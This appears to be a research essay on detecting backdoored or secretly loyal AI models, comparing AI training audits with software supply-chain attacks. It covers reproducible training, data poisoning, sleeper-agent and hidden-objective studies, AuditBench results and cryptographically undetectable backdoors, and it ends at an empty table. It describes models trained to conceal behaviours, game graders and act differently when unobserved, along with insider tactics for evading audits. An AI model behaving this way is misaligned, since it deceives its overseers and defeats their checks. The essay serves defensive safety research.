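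Wheeler could trace a mismatch to a particular bug and fix it, but a mismatch between student models might only reflect their teachers' different styles, leaving nothing to fix. Using several independent teachers would help, because a tester could see whether the suspect teacher's students were unusual compared with the rest.

The choice of teacher is also more restricted. Wheeler's second compiler could be old or simple, but a teacher like that would probably produce a less capable student, and the gap in ability could hide the difference the tester was looking for. A company with the world's most capable model might have no suitable independent teacher.

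### How independent are two teachers?

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that loyalties will probably differ between companies, because one attacker is unlikely to have access to all of them. It suggests having several companies' models check one another's work, but notes that this would fail if one attacker had compromised every company or if one company were so far ahead that no comparable model existed.

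Shared training data creates another problem, similar to that of two compilers with a shared ancestor. Companies collect much of the same text from the public web, so a poisoned page could affect both teachers. The web also contains more and more text written by other models, which could give apparently unrelated teachers a common influence.

Even a little shared data can make two teachers much more likely to carry the same hidden loyalty. Suppose each has a 1% chance of carrying a particular loyalty. If the chances are independent, both will carry it one time in 10,000. If half of each teacher's risk comes from data both companies use, both will carry it about one time in 200, or 50 times as often. The comparison is therefore better suited to catching an insider at one company than an attacker who poisons public data.

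Comparing the two students would also miss anything already in the base weights or training code, because both would share it. A match would therefore be evidence only about the teachers.

The closest published proposal seems to be *Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025), which suggests checking AI-written code with several models. This would take much less compute than training extra students and could catch bad code before anyone ran it, but it would not detect a disposition that the successor had absorbed from its training data.

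## Can a training run be checked and rebuilt like software?

Engineers can repeat a training run exactly and compare the result with the original, but outsiders have been able to do this only for small models, and it makes training several times slower. Re-running short, randomly chosen stretches of the training is more practical for larger models. Either method can catch someone who secretly changed the code or data during the run, but not poisoned text that was already in the dataset the developer meant to use. Rebuilding xz from its official tarball would likewise have reproduced the backdoor.

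### What would have caught the three software attacks?

Having a second person read every changed line would not have stopped Thompson or the SolarWinds intruders, who left the reviewed source clean. A second reader of the xz repository might have questioned the two unreadable test files or the stray full stop. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) suggest in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* that projects require a second person's approval for every change. But xz's only maintainer besides the attacker, Collin, was already short of time.

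Approval can also become automatic for trusted people. When Jia Tan asked Google's OSS-Fuzz service to stop testing the ifunc code, a bot labelled the request ready to merge because Jia Tan was a listed contact for xz and had a history of contributions. Lins and colleagues report that the change was merged soon afterwards.

To make a build reproducible, developers record the exact source, compiler and settings, and remove anything that varies between builds, such as the time of day. Rebuilding Orion on a clean machine would have exposed the swap, and SolarWinds now does this with its parallel builds. Rebuilding a program would have exposed Thompson's backdoor only if the tester had used an unaffected compiler, because the corrupted one reproduced itself exactly.

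Rebuilding xz would have exposed the backdoor only if the rebuild started from the repository rather than the tarball. Lins and colleagues report that Jia Tan added the altered helper script to the repository's list of files Git ignores, which kept it out of the public history.

Signatures would not have helped, because they were genuine for both xz and Orion. Some projects enter each signature in a public log that nobody can secretly edit. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) proposes such logs as one remedy for attacks like the one on xz, but a log would have shown only an authorised maintainer signing a normal release. Logs are more useful against stolen keys, because the key's owner can spot a signature she did not make.

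Each higher build level in the SLSA framework requires better provenance records. At level 1, the developer provides a record of how they built a package. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so a developer can't simply write a false one. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of reach of the build scripts.

Jia Tan made the xz tarballs by hand, so a distribution that required level 2 would have rejected them. Jia Tan could have switched to an automated build, but would then have had to put the altered script in the repository, where other people could read it. Level 3 would have made it harder for SUNSPOT to persist between builds, but the records could still have looked correct.

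| Check | Thompson's compiler | SolarWinds | xz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading every source change | No | No | Possibly |
| Rebuilding and comparing | Only with an unaffected compiler | Yes | Only from the repository |
| Checking the signature | No | No | No |
| Checking a provenance record | No | Probably not | Yes, if users had required an automated build |

Reviewers can also compare each new binary with the last. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which AI models summarised the differences between xz 5.4.7 and the backdoored 5.6.0, then judged whether the changes were malicious. GPT-5 answered correctly. The smaller GPT-5 mini did too when it read GPT-5's summaries, but it judged the update harmless when it read its own. This is only mild evidence that the method would catch a new attack, because xz is one famous case that GPT-5 may have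 known about from its training data. But the method needs neither the source nor a second build, so Orion's customers could have used it.

### Why two honest training runs differ

Engineers can compare two training runs the way they compare two software builds only if untampered runs match. These runs usually don't match, because computers round numbers as they add them.

Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

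Real processors keep more digits but have the same problem. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. After rounding to the 16-bit format common in AI, the total is 23.390625 in one order and 23.375 in another.

Training involves an enormous number of such sums. To save time, a graphics processor (GPU) splits each long sum among thousands of small units and combines their partial totals. How the work is split depends on the type and number of GPUs. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a tiny difference can grow. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same model on three types of GPU with the same software, random seed and settings meant to make runs repeatable, and still got different weights. Such models can be about equally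 accurate overall but give different answers to particular questions.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism from reproducibility, which people often confuse. A deterministic computation gives the same result every time on the same machine, while a reproducible one, in the paper's stricter sense, also gives that result on different hardware. Many training libraries offer a deterministic mode, which helps a company check its own work but may not let an outsider with different hardware do so.

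Besides rounding order, several other differences can prevent an exact rebuild. Some chips calculate *a* × *b* + *c* with one rounding and others with two. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Random number generators differ, and most data-loading software changes the order of the examples when the number of machines changes. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what an exact rebuild requires, including the whole dataset, the software versions, every setting and a description of the hardware. Many developers of "open" models publish only the weights and a general account of the data, which is far from enough.

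### What exact repetition costs

Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone could check it. They fixed the order of every addition and gave the training data a single order that did not depend on the number of machines. They computed a hash of the model's state after each step, and published the whole pre-training dataset and a checkpoint every 100 steps. An auditor can repeat any step on a single GPU, an ordinary CPU, or a recent Apple computer, and should get exactly the same bits.

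The run took 29.5 days on 48 high-end GPUs. Training was about five times slower than with standard, optimised software, and the hashes cut the speed by a further 22%. Partly for this reason, the team trained on 400 billion tokens, a tenth as many as the comparable OLMo 2 model, and its model scores lower on standard tests.

At the speeds the team reports, one of these GPUs would need roughly 15 minutes to repeat a step and more than two years to repeat the run. Gensyn therefore proposes dividing the work among many volunteers. The library that fixes the order of operations comes from *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) and was built to settle disputes over outsourced training. It is proprietary, so auditors who use it are checking Gensyn's work with Gensyn's own software. A cautious auditor would want an independent version, for the same reason that Wheeler wanted a second compiler.

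The table shows that other teams have made parts of the process repeatable with much less overhead. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its large model, describes deterministic software for pre-training, post-training and running the finished model. Several parts of a GPU used to add to the same total in whatever order they finished. Each part now stores its own total, and a final step combines these totals in a fixed order. NVIDIA's documentation page *bridge.recipes.utils.determinism_utils* describes a similar setting, which turns off a technique for sending data between GPUs while they calculate.

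| Work | What it makes repeatable | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | Running a finished model | 61.5% overhead |
| LMSYS, 2025 | Running a finished model, later extended to reinforcement learning | 34.35% overhead for running the model |
| DeepSeek, 2026 | Calculations throughout training and use | "Minimal" |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | Token probabilities during reinforcement learning | Between 2% faster and 4% slower |
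| Donaghy and colleagues, 2026 | All of pre-training, on different hardware | About five times slower |

The first two figures come from LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) deals with reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers. One program generates the answers and another updates the weights. The two should assign the same probability to each token, but they usually don't, because they split their sums differently.

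Earlier systems made both programs add in one agreed order, which could reduce training speed by up to 91%. Where partial totals had to be added, Zhu and colleagues first converted them to whole numbers, which give the same total in any order. With models of 30 to 35 billion weights, the two programs then agreed exactly, with almost no slowdown. This alone does not make a training run repeatable, because the guarantee covers the probabilities and not the weight updates. The guarantee also holds only on GPUs that give the same bits for each instruction.

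Companies have a commercial reason to do this work. In a 300-step test, Zhu and colleagues' model kept improving, while training with the ordinary software collapsed and that model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 34.3% to 2.2%. DeepSeek's report also mentions debugging and stability but not catching saboteurs. Still, a company that can repeat its calculations exactly has done much of the work needed to audit them.

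Even if making training deterministic cost nothing, repeating a whole run would mean paying for it twice. A software project can rebuild a program every night, but Hatta considers it unrealistic for most organisations to fully reproduce a trillion-weight model at 2026 prices, and suggests rebuilding samples of the run instead.

### Re-running parts of a training run

Saved checkpoints let an auditor check a sample of a training run. The auditor loads one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data up to the next, and compares the result with what the developer saved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposed this as a way for countries to check each other's declared training runs, and estimated in June 2025 that it was one to five years away. Since then, researchers have tested versions of it on small models and on post-training.

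The developer has to commit to its records before learning which parts the auditor will check. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) does this by hashing the checkpoints and placing the hashes in a public record. If a fraction *s* of the segments is fake and the auditor re-runs *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one fake is at least 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If a tenth of the segments were fake, 30 checks would catch at least one about 96% of the time.

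Nguyen and colleagues also tried a method that needed less computation because it looked only at statistics from each training step. It caught strong tampering that affected every step, but missed fabricated runs that copied their statistics from genuine ones. Re-running segments caught those fabricated runs. The models had no more than 500,000 weights. Checking a model took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training it again, mostly because the verifier did a full run for comparison.

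*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reduced the added computation to 14.3% for outsourced post-training. Auditors re-run random intervals of the training and allow for the small differences that hardware produces even in honest runs. None of the attacks tested succeeded, including one designed to stay within that allowance. But the method doesn't aim to catch every deviation, and it relies partly on the trainer losing a deposit if caught. That may deter a contractor who wants to save money, but an insider determined to plant a backdoor might accept the risk.

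Donaghy and colleagues argue that approximate checks could miss a backdoor, because a few poisoned examples can be enough to create one. An exact check allows no difference between the results, so a single undeclared document in a segment should make it fail.

This makes exact re-running effective against undeclared data scattered through a run. Gensyn's run had about 810 segments of 100 steps. If an insider had added 250 extra documents at random points, about 215 segments would have contained at least one, and re-running ten segments would have caught the tampering about 95% of the time. If all 250 had been in one segment, re-running ten would have had a 1.2% chance of catching it. An insider who knew about the checks would therefore concentrate the documents, although it is unclear whether a backdoor learned in one short burst would last through the rest of training.

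An attacker could also present segments of two different runs as one continuous run. Every segment would pass when re-run, and only the join would be false. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls this "glue-ing" and recommends low-compute tests of every segment, since a random sample would probably miss the join. Where the records are exact, an auditor can compare the hash at the end of each segment with the hash at the start of the next.

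### Finding 250 documents among 100 million

Re-running the training can't help if the poisoned documents are in the declared dataset, because every segment will match the original run. Somebody has to recognise the documents as harmful.

Suppose a dataset of 100 million documents contains 250 bad ones, which was enough to backdoor models with up to 13 billion weights in the study. A reviewer reads 10,000 documents at random. Each has a 0.00025% chance of being bad, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0000025)<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 2.5%. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 1.2 million documents. At one a minute, that would take about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work.

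A programmer can read every line of a 300-line patch in about an hour and ask why each line is there, though she may not understand what a bad line does. Nobody can give a reason for each of 100 million web pages in a training set, and a page of gibberish would not stand out much because the web has many such pages.

An automated filter can check every document, but it will also flag harmless text. If it caught all 250 bad documents and wrongly flagged one harmless document in 1,000, it would flag about 100,000 documents, one in 400 of them bad. Reading them all would take about ten months. Filtering is far better than sampling, provided that the filter can detect the attack.

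Good records can sometimes make the problem much smaller. If an insider adds 250 documents to a dataset the company has already approved, comparing the lists of document hashes from before and after will identify those 250. The reviewer is then in almost the same position as the programmer with her patch. This doesn't work if the 250 arrive in a delivery of ten million new documents, so an insider would do better to tamper with data before anyone approves it.

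### Where AI training is easier to audit

A Linux server runs code from thousands of separate projects, and Jia Tan could prepare the xz tarballs on a private computer. A large model is usually trained in one company's data centres, where the company can record who logs in, which code runs and which files change. Software companies can record the same things for their own builds, but they have much less control over the code they import.

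Engineers also get useful evidence from routinely monitoring the loss (the model's average prediction error) and the size of the updates to its weights during training. In an early attempt at its run, Gensyn's team noticed that the updates were slowly growing and traced this to a fault in its own code, which had been losing part of the learning signal. Sabotage that damaged training might show up in the same way, but a backdoor planted through 250 documents probably would not, because the documents make up such a tiny share of the data.

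Once investigators know a backdoor's trigger, they can use saved checkpoints to find roughly when the model learned the behaviour. They try the trigger on the checkpoint from the middle of the run, then on one from the middle of the earlier or later half, depending on the result, and so on. With 800 checkpoints, this takes about ten tests. In Gensyn's run, it would have narrowed the search to about 0.1% of the training data. The method works only if the company kept the checkpoints and the data, in the order it was used in training.

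Insiders may be able to edit these records, so the company also needs a way to detect changes. Each log entry can include the hash of the entry before it, so that anyone who alters an old entry has to alter every later one as well. For a large dataset, the company can hash each document, hash those hashes in pairs, and repeat until a single value remains. Changing any document changes that final value. With 100 million documents, an auditor needs about 27 hashes to confirm that a particular document was included. The company has to keep the final value where the people who manage the data cannot change it.

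The same approach protects the weights. When training ends, the company hashes the files and signs the hash, and its servers load only files with a valid signature. Companies often convert a model to a more compact format before they release it, which changes the hash, so they need a signed record of that conversion too. As with Orion, though, the company could sign weights that already contain a backdoor.

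### How well do AI companies protect their models?

Forethought's January 2026 note describes three levels of protection, called Plans A, B and C. At all three, the AI company tests the finished model for hidden behaviour.

| Level | Tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way | Prevents swaps of a deployed model or its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | No | Yes |
| Plan C | No | No |

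At Plan C, an insider can let the company test an honest model and then replace it with a doctored one. Better tests would not help, because the company would still run them on the honest model. Forethought considers this purely a computer security problem.

Plan B closes that route, so the attacker has to tamper with the model before the tests and hope the model passes them. Plan A also lets the company filter all the data and search it again if the tests find something odd. Forethought's author expects Plan B to be insufficient eventually and recommends it only as a temporary measure. Even under Plan A, the note suggests extra caution with data that a company creates partway through training, because an attacker with access to the unfinished model could tailor harmless-looking text to it.

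The author guessed that leading AI companies did not yet reliably prevent swaps, which would put them at Plan C, the lowest level. He thought companies would more likely than not reach Plan A before such attacks could become catastrophic, because capable AI systems would by then help build the tracking tools.

Research published since January makes Plan A look more achievable, but it gives little evidence about what companies do. Gensyn has tracked every document and every step of a real training run, though for a model far smaller than the leading ones. DeepSeek's report shows that a major developer can make its calculations repeatable, but it doesn't describe tamper-proof data records or controls to prevent someone from swapping a model. Moving from Plan C to Plan B should be much easier than reaching Plan A, since software companies have signed their releases for decades. But signing protects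 a model only if no single employee can both replace it and approve the new signature.

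## Can a finished model be inspected for a backdoor?

Testing a finished model can reveal some planted behaviours, including ones that ordinary questioning misses, but no existing test can show that a model has none. Developers still need these tests because replaying a training run will not expose poisoned text that was already in the declared dataset.

Investigators can disassemble a suspicious binary and examine its code. Freund traced slow logins to code inside liblzma, and FireEye decompiled an Orion component and found SUNBURST. Both could identify the instructions responsible, and other people could check them. A model's weights contain no such instructions. Each answer depends on billions of weights, most of which also help produce ordinary answers.

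A model is much easier to experiment on than a server. SUNBURST waited up to two weeks and checked for security tools before it did anything. A model's only information comes from its training and its input, so a tester can give it any date or any customer's name. She can also restart it from exactly the same state as often as she likes, record its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers), and change them to see the effect. Banerjee and Aarne call a test black-box if it uses only the model's inputs and outputs, and white-box if it examines the model's internals.

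The main difficulty is the number of possible inputs. If a trigger consists of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10<sup>25</sup> possibilities. Trying a billion of them a second would take about 300 million years. A practical test therefore needs a way to detect a backdoor without guessing the trigger.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known experiment on hidden triggers, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), is nearly three years old. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the standard safety training of the time. The behaviour survived, and was most persistent in the largest models. In one method, the researchers looked for prompts that led to bad behaviour and trained the model to respond well to them. This could teach the model to recognise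 its real trigger more precisely and behave well the rest of the time, which made the backdoor harder to detect.

The paper mainly tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that nobody can detect one. A few months later, Anthropic researchers reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) that a probe, a weighted sum of the same models' activations, could show when the models were about to misbehave. The probe scored a prompt with the trigger higher than one without it more than 99% of the time.

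The probe works only when the trigger is present, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for inspecting one before release. The researchers had also trained these models to switch sharply between two kinds of behaviour, which may have made the switch unusually easy to detect.

### Scanning for a trigger

For each possible label, Neural Cleanse, an older method for image classifiers, searches for the smallest change that would make the classifier give that label to any image. A label targeted by a backdoor needs an unusually small change, because the trigger alone is enough to produce it. The tester doesn't have to know the trigger or the label in advance. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* notes that attackers have responded with triggers that vary from one input to the next or depend on the meaning of a text.

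A language model can write almost anything, so a scanner has no short list of labels to check. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) instead uses the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. Its scanner prompts a model to reproduce pieces of its training data, then checks whether any of them cause the unusual internal patterns and outputs that triggers tend to produce. The scanner recovered working triggers from a range of models without being given the trigger or the behaviour beforehand.

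This is the closest thing to a virus scanner for language models, but it depends on the model having memorised something recognisable. It therefore works better when the backdoor's trigger is a fixed phrase than when it is a circumstance, such as signs that the user works for a bank.

An attacker can also make a backdoor require two triggers at once. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent that inserts flaws only when it sees both an American codebase and a particular company's name. If a scanner recovered only one of the two, testing that trigger alone would not produce the flaws. The developer's own tests would be unlikely to contain the company's name.

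### A blind search for a hidden objective

Auditors can also start from the model's behaviour. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective without telling them what the objective was.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in the automated graders that score a model's answers during post-training. One was that graders gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, even where chocolate made no sense. They then rewarded the model for exploiting most of these flaws and trained it not to reveal this. The model also exploited flaws that were described in the documents but left out of this later training, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from the graders.

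Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They questioned the model, searched the data, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that people can try to label with concepts such as "chocolate" or "flattery". The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

This is encouraging, but four teams and one model are a small sample. The successful teams had both weights and data, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The data was also unusually helpful because it contained documents describing the flaws the model exploited. An insider would avoid leaving such documents, and might use data that never entered the official records.

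### Comparing auditing tools

Once a team knows what is hidden in a model, it can't repeat the search to test a different tool. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench* and gave it 56 models to investigate.

All 56 were versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. The researchers chose 14 behaviours, ranging from constant flattery to a "secret loyalty", in this case a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions for each behaviour. They trained two on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and two on 40,000 invented documents that described a model behaving that way. They then trained all four not to admit the behaviour, one of each pair more strongly than the other.

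The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model. In each run it investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs for every combination of model and tools.

| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
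| Chat, plus changes to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus writing the start of the model's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |

The "helper" was another AI model that wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Without it, the last three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent used them badly. The agent never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

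These techniques probably work because a model trained to conceal something in its answers may still reveal it when writing something else. One set of models gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers, and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the models. When it had them write the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which was the trigger. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

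White-box tools helped less than the Marks experiment might suggest. On one version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the agent's successful runs from one out of 16 to eight, but two black-box tools reached 15. The agent sometimes failed to interpret good evidence from the tools. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder pointed to features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding. The honesty adjustment made models claim faults they didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

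How the researchers had trained a model mattered even more than the tools. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker concealment training, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. On this second group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Someone tampering with post-training data would probably use example conversations and could add concealment training, so the 22.2% is the more relevant figure for sabotage.

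Repeating the audit would help up to a point. If every run had an independent 22.2% chance of success, ten runs would find the behaviour about 92% of the time. But the chances differ greatly between behaviours, and repeating the audit doesn't help if the method can't find the behaviour. Ten runs would also produce 100 guesses, and most of them would be wrong.

The agent also had information that a real auditor lacks, namely that every model had a planted behaviour. The main experiment included no clean models, so it doesn't show how often the agent would wrongly report a planted behaviour in one. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the behaviours they added by narrow training may be easier to find than ones a model acquires more diffusely. On the other hand, the figures may be too pessimistic, because a more capable agent would probably use the tools better.

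The researchers also found a fault nobody had planted. While checking 11,060 of the agent's transcripts, they noticed that some models finished an answer and then made up the user's reply. They traced this to a bug in the data for the stronger concealment training, where an average of 11.2% of the example pairs had a user's message in place of the model's answer. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6% on prompts chosen to test for the fault. Access to the data let them work back from an odd symptom to its cause, much as Freund did with xz. But the symptom was conspicuous, and they found it only after training and auditing the models.

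### Training a model to see what it already knows

A newer method avoids the search for the trigger by training the suspect model a little further. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* that a model should need less training to display a behaviour it already has than to learn a new one. They train the model on open examples of the suspected behaviour but update only a small, random share of the adjustable weights. They then divide the model's score for the behaviour by the score it reaches when all those weights can change. A result near 1 suggests the behaviour was already there.

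To test this, they trained five small models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One of them left out warnings about obvious dangers. Each had a matching control model without the hidden behaviour. Ten black-box attacks, with 100 answers from each model per attack, could not distinguish the two groups. Limited training on 450 examples could, although the examples never mentioned the trigger. For four of the five behaviours, the difference between the groups was greatest when 3–10% of the weights could change. No model learned anything when too few weights could change, and the controls learned as much as the other models when too many could.

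The examples don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. Using examples on related subjects, the method told seven AuditBench models apart from an ordinary version of the same base model. For the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the examples were answers that dismissed a company's internal safety checks and urged rapid release.

The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6, an open Chinese model, claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights adjustable, the score was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

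An auditor could therefore test for a backdoor without knowing its trigger, but would still have to suspect roughly the right behaviour. Kane and colleagues chose the seven AuditBench models partly because they showed their behaviours clearly, and none of the seven had the pro-Russian loyalty. No one has yet compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit. It is a promising way to check a suspicion, and a company could use it to check a long list of them.

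### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Inspection also has a mathematical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can build certain backdoors that no efficient test will find, if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Suppose a tester receives either an honest model or a backdoored one and has to say which it is. Let *D* be any test that runs in a reasonable time (technically, polynomial time), and let *D* = 1 mean that the test reports a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if

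|Pr[*D*(backdoored) = 1] − Pr[*D*(honest) = 1]|

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the secret key gets longer. The test then raises the alarm almost equally often for both models, so it is useless.

The paper contains two main constructions. In the simpler one, the tester can only query the model. For example, a bank might hire a contractor to build a program for approving loans. The contractor adds a check that treats some minor details of each application as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the program reverses its decision. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the honest version. Only the contractor has the key needed to make valid signatures, so the bank could test applications for years without finding one where the result differs from the honest version's. The construction assumes only that nobody can forge the signatures.

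The xz backdoor also responded only to the holder of a private key, but investigators found it by reverse-engineering the library. The bank could likewise find the signature check if it could read the program.

The more surprising construction, which survives even that, applies to a simple learning method called random Fourier features. The trainer draws a large set of random numbers, uses them to transform each input, and then learns a weighted sum of the results. A dishonest trainer draws the numbers from a slightly different distribution with a regular pattern along one secret direction, and anyone who knows that direction can change the model's decision by slightly shifting an input along it. To everyone else, the numbers look like ordinary random numbers. Detecting the pattern would mean solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is intractable.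 This is unproven, but some modern encryption relies on closely related assumptions.

This second proof doesn't apply to today's language models. It covers random Fourier features, and the paper has a similar result for a simple network with one hidden layer. A large language model has many layers, and training changes all of them over a very large number of steps. The proof also assumes that the attacker controls the training, so it doesn't cover someone who can only slip 250 documents into a dataset.

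The signature construction comes closer, because in principle an attacker could add such a check to any model. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) shows how to build one from a language model's components. Even someone with all the weights should be unable to find an input that activates it, though they might notice that part of the model looks strange. An attacker would have to write this circuit directly into the weights, which is more like swapping a checkpoint than poisoning data.

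The theorem rules out a general test for every backdoor in every kind of model, but it leaves open whether the backdoors an insider could realistically plant in a language model are detectable. It also applies only to the finished model. In the random-features case, an auditor who chose the random numbers herself and reran the training would catch the substitution.

### Is a loyalty without a trigger easier to find?

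Testers have more chances to see a secret loyalty if it needs no trigger, because it can affect any conversation in which the principal's interests are at stake. If a model favoured its principal in 1% of relevant conversations, a tester who held 300 of them would have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. A backdoor with an obscure trigger might not appear in a billion conversations.

But the tester might not recognise a loyal model's bad behaviour when she sees it. If she finds a fixed trigger, she can enter it again, get the same bad result, and show it to colleagues. When a loyal model advises buying from a certain company, however, the advice might simply be good. To show that the model recommends the company slightly too often, she would need thousands of answers and an honest model for comparison.

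A model with a secret loyalty has no fixed trigger for a scanner to recover. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that such a model decides for itself when an action would help its principal and whether the risk of discovery is acceptable. It may act in one situation and do nothing in another that looks almost the same.

According to the post, defenders have a compensating advantage because the number of plausible principals is limited. An attacker can choose any string of characters as a trigger, but few people would bother to make a model loyal to a random stranger. A company could list governments, large companies, AI developers and powerful individuals, and test for loyalty to each. For instance, it could ask the model the same question about two rival countries, changing only the names, and check whether the model's reasoning differs.

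Each of these tests takes a lot of work, because it has to cover many subjects and separate loyalty from ordinary bias. Testing a long list of candidates also produces false alarms. With 500 candidates and a 5% significance level, a model with no hidden loyalty would fail about 25 tests by chance. The company would need a stricter threshold, and therefore more data for each candidate.

White-box tests might eventually do better. The post suggests looking for traces of deliberation, since a model that considers helping its principal and decides against it still has to represent the principal, the opportunity and the risk. Testers could also check whether the model assigns a noticeable probability to disloyal actions it doesn't take. Both ideas are research proposals, and the AuditBench results suggest that turning such signals into a reliable tool will take a lot of work.

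Loyalties that are activated by a password and loyalties that are narrow would be especially hard to find. If a loyalty stays inactive until the model receives a password, there may be no deliberation to detect before then, and the tester must again search for a trigger. A narrow loyalty can go undetected because it appears only with certain people. The narrow loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's paper got past black-box audits, according to the paper's title.

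Banerjee and Aarne add that a model capable of scheming could hide its aims from evaluators. The more sophisticated the model's loyalty, the less its behaviour in tests would reveal about its behaviour elsewhere.

### How much confidence do current audits justify?

AI companies already rely on audits of this kind in their public risk assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates it "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive (affecting their behaviour generally). It argues, in part, that the company's alignment tests would probably have found such misalignment.

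For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, as a triggered backdoor would, Anthropic instead says the expected harm is low, and relies partly on other safeguards to limit the damage. It admits that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It assesses deliberately engineered misalignment separately and also rates that risk as low.

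METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also describes METR as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

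METR calls its review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers judged the company's account of its tests and did not inspect the models. The review also dealt with misalignment in general, most of which would arise by accident. Someone who deliberately planted a loyalty could train the model against the company's tests until it passed them, so audits are less reliable for detecting sabotage than for detecting accidental misalignment.

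## Who would be in a position to notice?

Programmers in another part of Bell Labs spotted the oddities in Thompson's compiler, a database engineer investigated xz, and a customer reverse-engineered Orion. None of them had helped make the software. SolarWinds' own engineers had searched for a flaw in Orion months earlier and found nothing.

These users all had the program on their own machines, where they could measure it, take it apart or compare it with another copy. Freund and the Bell Labs group also had the source code, while FireEye found the backdoor without it. Freund and FireEye didn't need the maker's permission to publish, and both went public the day after their first private warning.

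The table shows who has similar access to an AI model. Its last row covers outside evaluators whom some AI companies began letting into their offices in 2026.

| Group | What they can run | What they can inspect | Can they publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
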